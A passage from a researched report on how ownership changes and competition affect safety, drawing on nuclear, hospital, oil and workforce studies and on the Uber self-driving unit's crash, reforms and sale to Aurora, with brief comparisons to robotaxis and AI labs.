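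Hausman acknowledged that this reasoning has limits. Limited liability means that a plant's owner would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, so the profit motive alone gives too little protection. The reasoning also depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, because otherwise an owner might make more money by running a faulty reactor than by repairing it. Catastrophes are too rare to measure, so Hausman had to assume that their risk rises and falls with that of smaller incidents.

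Hausman's last caveat is that owners of plants about to close have few future profits to protect and may skip repairs. A self-driving unit is in much the same position when its parent company is about to stop funding it, so the nuclear result is least reassuring for the months before an exit.

The sales changed both who owned each reactor and how the owner earned money, and the study cannot separate their effects. The industry also consolidated, but this probably did little to reduce competition, since the reactors were competing with fossil fuel plants. The nuclear evidence is therefore mostly about new owners and their incentives.

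### Hospitals under new owners

*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 American hospitals bought by other hospitals or hospital groups between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that did not change owners. The comparison group excluded hospitals within five miles of an acquired one, because weaker local competition might have changed those hospitals too.

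By the third year after the purchase, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission had changed by −0.03 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.20 to 0.14. An acquisition might therefore have led to anywhere from 2 fewer deaths to 1.4 more per 1,000 patients, but a large average effect is unlikely. Readmissions did not change significantly either, but patients' ratings of their care fell by about as much as a drop from the 50th percentile to the 41st.

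Acquired hospitals also got better at following recommended procedures, such as those for treating pneumonia. But almost all of this improvement came before the purchase, so Beaulieu and colleagues did not credit it to the new owners. A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the purchases caused it.

Patients' ratings fell mainly at hospitals whose buyers already had poor ratings. Harvard Medical School, where several of the researchers work, suggested that acquisitions spread low-quality care but not high-quality care. This result is for a subgroup, and patients' ratings do not measure deaths or injuries. Still, it is a reason to look at the buyer's record when a company claims that a purchase will bring good safety habits.

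An average effect near zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged rural hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, stroke and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. But *Expecting Harm?* (Dranove, Gaynor and Geddes, 2025) found that acquired rural hospitals were much more likely to close their maternity units. Serious health problems among mothers rose slightly. Newborns did no worse on average, and newborns covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, did better.

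The clearest improvement was in Germany. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Eren Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) compared 125 hospitals acquired between 2012 and 2016 with 821 that had stable ownership. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.24 percentage points more at the acquired hospitals (95% interval 0.44 to 2.04). That difference is nearly a tenth of the death rate, which was about 12.8%.

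Eren Bayindir and colleagues think the reason is investment. Acquired hospitals became 6.6 percentage points more likely to have a catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries. There was some sign that they were already adding these laboratories faster before the sale, which weakens the explanation a little. Stroke deaths did not fall significantly. Stroke care depends more on coordination between departments, and the researchers suggest that this is harder to improve during the upheaval of an acquisition than a service that mainly needs equipment.

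*Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration* covers a poorly funded community hospital that an academic hospital group bought and fully integrated. The community hospital's death rate fell by 0.71 percentage points, or 27%. Readmissions also fell, but they had been falling before the merger. One success cannot show how often full integration works, and hospitals are probably more eager to publish successes than failures.

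### Buyers who plan to sell again

Private equity firms buy companies to improve their profits and later sell them. The review *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites research in which adverse events, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4% among Medicare patients at hospitals bought by private equity firms, compared with other hospitals. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after such firms bought primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits.

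Workers may be safer after a buyout. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity firms bought publicly traded American companies. They found no such fall when the companies were already privately owned.

The results may differ because employers pay for many workplace injuries themselves, through compensation and lost working time, while a patient's fall may cost a hospital much less. That would fit Hausman's account of the reactors. But the studies cover different industries and measure different harms, so other explanations are possible.

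### How a merger creates new hazards

Researchers can learn little about the first few weeks after a purchase from results measured three years later. *Hospital mergers and the risk to patient safety* (Haas, Berry and Reynolds, 2018) describes interviews with more than 70 people, mostly doctors, about what went wrong after hospitals merged or formed partnerships. The interviews show how competent staff can become dangerous when their surroundings change, though not how common such problems are.

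Some of the risk came from new kinds of patients. One emergency department began seeing more children after a new partnership, but it had no reliable system for converting pounds to kilograms. A paediatrician there gave a child twice the right dose of an anti-seizure drug. Changes in equipment, suppliers and procedures also caused problems, because unfamiliar tools took doctors' attention away from patients.

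Haas thought new workplaces were the most common source of risk. An anaesthetist working late at night in a newly merged hospital had trouble finding the room where a patient had stopped breathing. A doctor whom Haas and colleagues interviewed knew the medicine but said, "I just don't know how to get things done around here."

Staff did not always follow written rules when doctors moved between hospitals, either. In AHRQ's *In Conversation With… Susan Haas, MD, MSc* (2019), Haas recalled sending a doctor to another hospital after firm assurances that nobody there would handle more than three women in active labour at once. The doctor came back after delivering 11 babies alone in 24 hours. The hospital had posted a backup doctor's name on the wall, but staff did not call that person, a problem that an auditor comparing the two hospitals' documents would have missed.

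Haas recommended that clinical leaders from both sides visit each other's wards before a merger and discuss how they handle emergencies. Often nobody with the right knowledge is involved early enough. Haas and two co-authors wrote, in an article quoted by RevCycleIntelligence, that the teams carrying out mergers typically have "little expertise in patient safety". Haas said in CRICO's *Ariadne Labs System Expansion Toolkit* that airlines are more careful, since they follow a systematic process before putting pilots in unfamiliar planes after a merger.

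A technology company that buys a rival could have similar problems. Its engineers might test unfamiliar sensors using procedures written for their own, or send cars into a city whose hazards only the seller's staff understood.

### Changes in the number of rivals

To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher needs a case where the number of rivals changes but the owners do not. England came close in 2006, when National Health Service reforms increased competition between hospitals. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) used records from 162 hospitals, with about 68,000 discharges a year from each. Patients were less likely to die where more competition was possible, and their treatment cost no more.

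*Why hospital mergers may harm care quality*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that heart-attack deaths fell by nearly 3% for each 10-point fall in market concentration. Gaynor attributes this to hospitals competing on quality when the government sets their prices. Later results are less consistent. Eren Bayindir and colleagues cite research that linked more competition in England to worse results for hip and knee replacements, and a German study that found no benefit for heart-attack patients.

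More competition can also weaken safety checks. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) shows this with data from 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, even though other people had to breathe the exhaust. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and a station that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer if there were other stations to go to.

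The hospitals and the testing stations differ in who suffers when quality is poor. Patients want safe treatment, so they have a reason to choose a safer hospital, while drivers have a reason to choose a careless testing station. Competition should therefore improve safety when customers can recognise it and want it for themselves, but may reduce it when the danger is to somebody else.

### New owners and fewer rivals together

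Many mergers change both the owner and the number of rivals, and these have the worst results. Setzler (2025), in *Labor and Product Market Power, Endogenous Quality*, studied nearly 150 mergers between American hospitals in the same local market and compared the merged hospitals with similar ones in other markets. All the mergers left competition weak enough to meet the official threshold for presumed harm. The death rate among heart-failure and pneumonia patients at the merged hospitals rose by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, from a base of between 12% and 13%.

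The merged hospitals also raised their prices by about 7%, while the number of staff per patient fell by nearly 7%. Setzler attributes part of the harm to the labour market. Nurses with few other local employers are less able to leave when pay or conditions get worse, and wages at the merged hospitals fell by 2% to 4%. A merged hospital with more power over its staff gains by employing fewer of them, and patients get worse care. These results from another industry are evidence that workers lose bargaining power after mergers, an effect that the economic models of AI races leave out.

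Beaulieu and colleagues found no change in deaths after American hospital acquisitions over part of the same period. Their result most likely differs from Setzler's because their sample included many buyers from elsewhere, 39% of them from another state, while all of Setzler's mergers removed a local rival. This suggests that losing a competitor did more damage than getting a new owner. The comparison is rough, however, because Setzler looked at two dangerous conditions, while Beaulieu and colleagues counted deaths among all their patients. They also got similar results for buyers from the same state, though not all of these were necessarily local competitors.

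A regulator can try to limit the harm by attaching conditions to a merger. Chun, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust*, studied seven hospital mergers that American states had exempted from federal competition law in return for limits on prices or profit margins. The limits held prices down, but deaths within 30 days rose by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 13.8%. In highly concentrated markets, the rise was 0.5 points greater than after similar mergers without such conditions. Across all markets, the difference in overall deaths between the two groups was not statistically significant.

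Chun and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a hospital that chooses its quality of care after the state has fixed its price. The most profitable level of quality is

z = [e/(1 + e)] × (p − c)/d.

Here p is the fixed price, c is the basic cost of treating a patient, d is the cost per patient of one more unit of quality, and e is the percentage increase in patients when quality improves by 1%. With p = 100, c = 60, d = 1 and e = 1, the hospital chooses a quality of 20. If a merger leaves patients with fewer alternatives and e falls to 0.5, quality drops to about 13. If the price also falls to 90, quality drops to 10.

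The same formula helps explain why German acquisitions had better results, although German hospitals also have fixed prices. If the merger in the example cut the basic cost from 60 to 40 and left the price at 100, quality would return to 20 despite the weaker competition. Eren Bayindir and colleagues argue that fixed payments do not cover the costs of some German hospitals, so those hospitals have nothing to invest until a buyer brings capital. They found fewer heart-attack deaths after acquisitions, even in markets with little competition. A self-driving unit that runs out of money and finds a rich buyer may resemble those hospitals, while a merger between two well-funded rivals is more like the mergers Setzler studied.

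The table sorts the main studies by what changed.

| What changed | Study | Result for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, and how the owner earns money | Hausman; Lei and Tsai | Fewer unsafe events at reactors; a much smaller effect in the reanalysis |
| Mainly the owner | Beaulieu and colleagues | Hospital deaths −0.03 points (−0.20 to 0.14) |
| Mainly the owner | Eren Bayindir and colleagues | Heart-attack deaths −1.24 points (−2.04 to −0.44) |
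| Number of rivals | Gaynor and colleagues | Fewer hospital deaths with more competition |
| Number of rivals | Bennett and colleagues | Laxer emissions tests with more competition |
| Both | Setzler | Heart-failure and pneumonia deaths up 0.5 to 0.8 points |
| Both, with limits on prices or profits | Chun and colleagues | Hospital deaths up 0.8 points |

All of these studies face the selection problem, because owners choose which sites to sell. Merging hospitals often argue that one of them would otherwise have to close. If so, the right comparison is with a closed hospital, which data sets of working hospitals don't include.

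### Do the same conditions hold for self-driving cars and AI?

New owners kept reactors safe in an industry where failures were visible, shutdowns were expensive and an inspector could close the plant. Robotaxis meet some of these conditions. A crash on a city street is easy to see, but a near miss may be recorded only in the company's own logs, and regulators accused Cruise of withholding information even about a crash. Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether the cars are safe. If the acceptable rate were one death per 100 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they met it.

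A reactor makes money every day, so its owner loses income as soon as it shuts down. A robotaxi company that loses money on every ride may save cash by stopping its service, but it loses its prospects, as Cruise did after its crash. Fear of that loss should make a company careful while it still expects to grow, but not once its owner has privately decided to leave the business.

California used its power to stop Cruise's driverless cars, but that power is less useful once a company has moved to driver assistance. The human driver is then responsible for the car, so it can be harder to tell after a crash whether the software was at fault, and the carmaker may avoid some of the cost.

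Frontier labs would lose revenue if they withdrew a model, and their customers will notice many everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives wrong advice. But no American agency licenses and inspects these labs as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does reactors, so a lab that finds a hidden fault has less reason to fear a forced shutdown. The greatest danger in the economic models of AI is a catastrophe, a risk that Hausman could not measure even for nuclear plants.

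The people at risk also differ. A robotaxi passenger wants a safe ride, but a pedestrian has no say in which company's cars are on the street. Users of an AI system may likewise prefer a more powerful model even if it is more dangerous to everyone else. The English hospital results are therefore a better guide to safety for passengers and users than for the public, for whom the emissions tests may be the closer comparison.

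## Staff surveys and employment records after acquisitions

After a company changes owner, employment records can help show whether it still has the people who understand its hazards. Staff surveys and health records give less direct evidence of whether those people still speak up. Death rates and shutdown counts don't show either of these things, because they measure the results of the change, usually years later.

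### How many acquired workers leave

Many people leave technology companies within a few years even without an acquisition, so a departure rate means little without a comparison. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records to compare people who started at the same company in the same year. About 295,000 of them joined when the company bought their start-up, and more than 5 million were hired directly. The records cover about 3,700 start-ups bought between 1990 and 2011.

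After one year, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. After three years, the figures were 62% and 54%. The gap was almost the same when Kim compared only people of the same sex with similar pay and age.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most acquired workers have no say in who buys theirs. To test this, Kim scored each company by how often its former staff joined young companies rather than established ones. The first-year gap was 25 percentage points when the start-up scored higher than its buyer and 17 otherwise. A similar mismatch made almost no difference to ordinary hires, who presumably knew what kind of company they were joining.

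### A safety team of 20

Suppose a start-up has a safety team of 20, and only two of them know why one braking test has to use a wet road. If each has a 33.9% chance of leaving within a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both leave is 0.339 × 0.339, or about 11.5%. The table compares this team with 20 ordinary hires, using Kim's average rates.

| | Ordinary hires | Acquired workers |
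|---|---|---|
| Expected number left on the team after one year | 17.6 | 13.2 |
| Expected number left on the team after three years | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Chance that both experts have gone after one year | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Chance that both experts have gone after three years | 29% | 39% |

Acquired workers are just under three times as likely as ordinary hires to leave in their first year. If only two people know how to do a task, the team loses it when both leave, which is nearly eight times as likely if both were acquired. With ten such tasks, each known to a different pair, the chance of losing at least one within a year would be about 70% for acquired workers, compared with 14% for ordinary hires.

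The assumption that departures are independent is probably wrong. Two people who share a task often share a manager, and a buyer may close their whole group. If each leaves with probability p and the correlation between their departures is ρ, the chance of losing both is p² + ρp(1 − p). With ρ at 0.3, the first-year risk for the acquired team rises from 11.5% to 18%. If the two always leave or stay together, the risk is 34%.

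*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) provides direct evidence that departures cluster. It found that staff turnover rose significantly when a founder left. The study focused on founders who died early, because a founder who resigns may be leaving a failing company that the staff would have left anyway. One departure could also make another less likely, for instance if the buyer responds to one expert's resignation by offering another expert a large bonus to stay.

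The table also slightly overstates how many people arrive, because Kim left out the roughly 10% of acquired workers who never really joined the buyer. If that applies to two of the 20, about 12 remain after one year and 7 after three.

### Who leaves, and where their knowledge goes

Safety experts may leave faster than the average acquired worker. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, made a similar comparison using more than 30 million résumés and two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies. Acquired workers again left at a much higher rate than hired workers, and the difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees. Departures were highest in critical executive, technical and commercial roles. In Kim's data, the gap was also slightly wider for the best-paid quarter of staff, but only from the second year, perhaps because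 they waited to receive shares promised at the sale.

Staff of large companies seem to leave more slowly. In deals where both companies had at least 2,000 employees, about 18% of the acquired company's staff had left after 18 months, according to Revelio Labs' *These Employees Should Brush Off Their Resumes After an Acquisition*. At that rate, 16 of the 20 would remain and the chance of losing both experts would be only 3%. Argo and Cruise were about that size, but large job losses followed both exits, so this average is a poor guide to either.

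A buyer's options for limiting departures depend on whether people resign or lose their jobs, which Kim's records do not show. Arnold, Milligan and colleagues (2023), in *Job Transitions and Employee Earnings After Acquisitions*, used Canadian tax records and found that job changes jumped at acquired firms in the year after a deal but did not increase at the buyers. About 75% of the moves with a recorded reason were involuntary. Where most departures are involuntary, a buyer could keep many of its safety staff by not dismissing them. Start-ups may be different, since Kim found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left, which is some evidence against mass dismissals.

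Kim's published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, reports that acquired workers were more likely to stay if they had been at the start-up a long time, if its founders remained, or if the buyer ran it as a separate unit. A separate unit may keep its safety experts for longer, but engineers elsewhere in the company have less chance to learn from them.

Knowledge that the buyer loses may still be used elsewhere. Kim's *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2020) found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which acquired workers founded companies. Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that some of these companies compete with the buyer. Buying one rival can therefore lead to new ones, staffed by people who remember the old company's near-misses but no longer have its logs. Individual careers vary. Nat Beuse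 went from Uber's self-driving unit to Aurora, while Steve Kenner left Cruise as General Motors absorbed it.

### Trust and the willingness to report

Engineers who stay after an acquisition are of limited use to safety if they stop reporting faults. The best evidence on how acquired staff feel comes from Cai, Prat and Yu (2026). *Mergers and Non-contractible Benefits* covers 361 mergers completed between 2008 and 2020. It compares current employees' ratings on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, before and after each deal, allowing for earlier trends.

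Ratings of pay and work-life balance barely changed. Ratings of what Cai and colleagues call the "soft" side of work, which includes culture, management and career prospects, fell by about 6% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings normally vary. This is a small drop, enough to move a typical company from the 50th percentile to about the 48th if ratings follow a bell curve. But the decline was larger at acquired firms than at their buyers by about 15% of a standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 44th. The fall lasted, but much of it came a couple of quarters after the deal, so a survey in the first month would probably have missed it.

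To find out why, they generated sample reviews with AI and measured how closely real reviews resembled them. Some samples were complaints that the company had broken unwritten promises, and others were complaints that staff and the new managers wanted different things. Both kinds of complaint became more common after mergers, but broken promises explained the decline better.

This matters for safety because people who report hazards are often protected by an unwritten promise. Suppose a test engineer delayed three releases under the old management and was never punished for it. Her contract doesn't include this protection, and a new manager may not know about it. After Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods, many employees described closer monitoring and a more punitive atmosphere, according to Cai and colleagues. People in such a workplace have good reason to keep quiet about their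 mistakes.

A low rating for management is not evidence that anyone has stopped reporting hazards. Staff may be unhappy because the new owner has imposed stricter testing, or satisfied at a company where nobody raises concerns. Satisfaction does not always fall after a merger. *Administration of Strategic Agreements in Public Hospitals*, a review of hospital mergers, cites research that found a small, short-lived rise in satisfaction, and other studies that found more stress and sickness absence.

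Methods already used in hospitals would show far more about safety reporting than Glassdoor can, if companies applied them before an acquisition and again a year later. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a trial of a new reporting system, asked nurses before and after the change whether colleagues would freely speak up about a danger to patients and whether staff felt that mistakes were held against them. The researchers also counted how many incidents were reported each week and how many of those were near-misses.

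Such a survey would need to separate safety specialists' answers from everyone else's. *Exploring the safety reporting culture among healthcare practitioners in Saudi hospitals* found that managers and staff in quality, safety and risk roles viewed their hospitals' handling of mistakes more favourably than healthcare assistants and paramedics did. A buyer that asked only its safety department whether people felt free to report might get an overly positive answer.

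### Stress and illness

Medical records cover people who would never choose to write a Glassdoor review. *How Do Mergers Affect the Mental Health of Employees?* (Bach, Baghai and colleagues, 2024) links Swedish employment and health records for 573,771 people whose companies merged at some point. It uses difference-in-differences, with staff whose companies merged later as the comparison group.

Diagnoses of mental illness among workers rose by 9% after a merger, with depression up 7.5% and anxiety up 11%. Antidepressant use rose by about 3%. Only 2% of these workers had a diagnosis in a typical year before the merger, so a 9% rise means about two more people per 1,000. The diagnoses come from hospitals and specialists, so they leave out strain that a family doctor treated or that went untreated.

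Troubled companies might be more likely both to merge and to make their staff ill, so Bach and colleagues also compared completed mergers with 38 that the companies had abandoned. Mental health problems, counting both diagnoses and medication, rose by 7% among staff of the merged companies relative to staff of companies that abandoned their mergers. The sample of abandoned mergers is small, but the result makes it harder to attribute the increase to the companies' condition before the merger.

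Staff at the buyers suffered too, although less than staff at the acquired companies. Problems also increased among people who kept their jobs, especially those whose pay fell or whose type of work changed. Mergers within one industry had worse effects than other mergers. This is a concern for safety because a company buying a direct rival has the most to learn from the rival's staff, but may also put them under the most strain.

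Less educated and blue-collar workers were more affected than professionals. At a self-driving car company, test drivers might therefore have a harder time than the engineers who read their reports. Senior executives' mental health did not get worse and may have improved slightly, so the people in charge of a merger may underestimate its effects on everyone else. Bach and colleagues did not measure errors or hazard reports, so the link from stress to accidents remains a plausible guess.

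### Safety staff in particular

None of these studies identifies safety staff, and no study appears to follow them through an acquisition. Kim could not see anyone's occupation. Ng and Stuart's method looks more promising because résumés usually give job titles, so researchers could search them for safety engineers.

The closest evidence comes from an oil merger. In 2007, the Norwegian company Statoil (now Equinor) merged with Norsk Hydro's oil and gas business. The merged company moved about a third of employees to different posts, and many took on new tasks without enough training, according to *Code red*, Gullfaks Industriminne's history of the Gullfaks oil field. In May 2010, Statoil had a serious well incident on the Gullfaks C platform. The regulator concluded that only chance had prevented a blowout or explosion, according to NewsinEnglish.no.

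The regulator ordered follow-up studies, and Statoil commissioned one from the research institute IRIS. Gullfaks Industriminne reports that the IRIS study found that job cuts, staff rotation and a weaker system of safety representatives had reduced competence offshore. Kim's method would have counted the rotated workers as retained, even though they were new to their posts.

The merger was probably not the only cause, because Gullfaks already had a local culture that tolerated departures from procedure. Oil IT Journal's *Study shows Statoil Hydro merger was smart move* reported on a three-year study in which most people had come to see the merger as a success. But a merger that goes well for most of a company can still leave one platform short of experience.

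Workers on Gullfaks C and their unions had complained about safety for months before the incident. BP also knew of risks at its Texas City refinery before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Shortly after it acquired Amoco, BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company, according to Merritt (2007), who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board. Two years before the explosion, BP's own auditors found that the refinery's budgets were too small to deal with the risks it had already identified.

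## Uber's self-driving unit and its sale to Aurora

Uber's self-driving unit, like BP, had evidence of a hazard before anyone died. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed videos from inside its test cars and caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. On 18 March 2018, another operator in Tempe, Arizona, was streaming a television show on her phone when the car she was supervising hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Within three years, the unit had rebuilt its safety practice and Uber had sold the unit to Aurora, so some of what the unit learned can be traced to a new owner.

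### The death in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software, was driving itself at about 45 mph at night. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

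The software calculated that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds to go before impact. Its designers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden stops and the operator could take over. By then, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was designed not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

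Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. The unit had set it to switch off in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

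The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also cited failures by the unit, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. It attributed the unit's failures to an "inadequate safety culture". The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager working only on the risks of road testing. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, said the unit "did not make safety the top priority", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

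The unit had several safeguards on paper. It pointed cameras at its operators but rarely watched the recordings. It had a drug-testing policy but did not test this operator, even after the crash. It encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but nobody had reported her. A buyer that read only the unit's policies in early 2018 would have greatly overestimated its safety practices.

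### What the unit changed before the sale

The unit stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and its own software no longer delayed braking by one second. The software also kept pedestrians' earlier positions even when it reclassified them. The unit simulated the Tempe crash with the newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Although this was the unit's evaluation of its own software, the NTSB agreed that keeping Volvo's system active made testing safer.

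The unit also put a second person back in each car. It installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It set up a safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management. The teams responsible for operational safety and training moved into that department, so they no longer reported to the people running the tests. Under a new system called "concern reporting", any employee could ask the unit to suspend testing.

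Uber hired a law firm, LeClairRyan, to review the unit's safety culture. The firm recommended an independent board, and Uber appointed one with six members in October 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Uber announces independent self-driving safety and responsibility board* (2019). The board's chair, George Snyder, ran an aviation safety consultancy, and the other members included a former Boeing test pilot and a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They were to meet every quarter to review the unit's policies and point out risks.

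Uber published more about its methods than its competitors did. The blog post *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018) noted that about 90% of developers had not yet published a safety report, and that Uber's was much more detailed than usual. Five other companies had released one by then, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018). Uber released its report together with the outside review of its culture, and published its safety case framework in July 2019. Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars* reported that Uber wanted the rest of the industry to join in.

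The unit was much further from finishing its safety management system. In May 2019 it told the NTSB that full implementation would take four to five years. The NTSB recommended that it complete the system with at least four parts:

- safety policy, which sets out methods and responsibilities;
- safety risk management, which decides what controls the company needs;
- safety assurance, which checks whether the controls work;
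- safety promotion, which covers training and communication.

A second safety report in August 2020 described new internal procedures for managing safety, according to Claims Journal (2020). Aurora took over the unit in January 2021, 20 months after the May 2019 estimate. By then, the unit should have been between a third and two-fifths of the way through its own schedule.

Aurora's praise for the unit's "strong safety culture" needs some qualification. About a year before the sale, the NTSB had said only that the unit's plan for a safety management system, together with closer oversight of operators, "begins to address" the weaknesses behind the crash. At that time the unit was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had greatly improved its rules and organisation but had hardly tested them in the conditions where the old ones had failed.

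### The terms of the sale

Uber kept an interest in the unit's future by taking a $400 million stake in Aurora. Aurora announced on 7 December 2020 that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would join its board and that the two companies had agreed to connect Aurora's vehicles to Uber's ride-hailing network. Uber would therefore lose money if Aurora had a serious crash, and Khosrowshahi could ask about safety as a board member. A seller that is paid only in cash has much less reason to care what the buyer does with the safety staff and records it acquires.

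Chris Urmson, who co-founded and runs Aurora, praised the unit's technology and safety work on the company's behalf in *Tenacity and Grit* (Urmson, 2020). The page is dated "July 12, 2020", but Urmson writes that Aurora had announced the purchase that day. Software probably misread 7/12/2020, the European way of writing 7 December. Anyone who trusts the printed date would think Aurora had publicly praised the unit five months before the deal.

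### People and outside advisers

Most of the unit's 1,200 staff were to move to Aurora, which had 600 employees of its own. If all 1,200 had moved and then left at the average first-year rate for people whose start-up is bought, 34%, about 790 would have remained. The acquired staff could therefore have formed a majority of Aurora's workforce, which is unusual in an acquisition. That gave the unit's methods a better chance of surviving than they would have had inside a much larger company.

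The unit's head of safety, Nat Beuse, joined Aurora, although its chief did not. Beuse had overseen vehicle-safety research for the US Department of Transportation, then led the unit's safety team and became Aurora's vice president of safety, according to a Transportation Research Board speaker biography. He was in charge of the unit's rebuilt safety practice at the time of the sale, and was still speaking for Aurora on safety in 2024.

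Steve Kenner, the unit's director of product safety engineering in 2019, later took his expertise to a competitor, Cruise, as its chief safety officer.

The advisory board is the clearest evidence that Uber's safety practices carried over to Aurora. In June 2021, five months after the sale closed, *Our updated Safety Report and first-ever Safety Advisory Board* (Beuse, 2021) named seven outside experts who would advise Aurora. They included all six people Uber had appointed in 2019. The seventh, Karen Rasmussen, ran a safety association for trucking companies, which suited Aurora's decision to launch trucks first.

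Chance is not a plausible explanation for that overlap. Neither is a general trend towards outside advice, because a company following a trend would have picked its own advisers. These six already knew the unit's history and could compare what Aurora told them with what they had heard at Uber. But the list of names does not show whether they had the same access at Aurora or whether Aurora acted on their advice.

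### Two safety case frameworks

In August 2021, Aurora published its own safety case framework. *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) divides the overall claim, that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, among five principles: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. More than two years earlier, Kenner (2019) had presented the same five to a federal workshop as the principles of Uber's unit. Uber's framework had the same overall claim, according to Quartz.

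The table gives the claim under each of the five principles, in the version Aurora updated in January 2023. The last column matches each claim with a failure in Tempe that it would have covered. These matches are only illustrative, but they show how well the principles fit the crash that Uber's unit was recovering from when it presented them.

| Principle | Aurora's claim | Related failure in Tempe |
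|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | The software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk |
| Fail-safe | The vehicle is acceptably safe when there are faults and failures | The only backup was one operator, who was looking at her phone |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every issue it identifies as an unreasonable risk | Operators had met jaywalkers on test drives, but the software still made no allowance for them |
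| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | The unit had caught operators using phones but rarely checked the videos |
| Trustworthy | The "self-driving enterprise" is trustworthy | The unit had no safety division or formal safety plan |

The phrase "self-driving enterprise" also links Uber's unit to Aurora. The unit had used it for the vehicle together with the company around it, and a slide presentation by Lieu (2021) used it for Aurora. Both frameworks covered the organisation as well as the car. Urmson admired the Uber unit's attention to "organizational safety", including whether employees understood the safety policies.

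Aurora said little about these origins when it published the framework. Aurora (2021) called it the first to cover both trucks and passenger cars, and Beuse said in the same announcement that "no other company currently operating in our industry" had shared one. His claim depended on the word "currently", because Uber's unit had shared one in 2019 but no longer operated as a separate business. Only eight months earlier, Urmson had credited the unit with being the first to share one.

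Some of Aurora's framework appears to be new. Uber's unit had focused on ride-hailing, while Aurora extended the method to heavy trucks on highways.

The shared principles and overall claim suggest a common outline, but they do not show how many of the detailed claims came from Uber. Aurora published only the top four levels of its framework, and a claim such as the one that only qualified operators may have access to vehicles and keys sits five levels below the overall claim. A match at that level would be stronger evidence of copying than the shared principles are, because detailed claims reflect particular decisions about hiring, equipment and testing.

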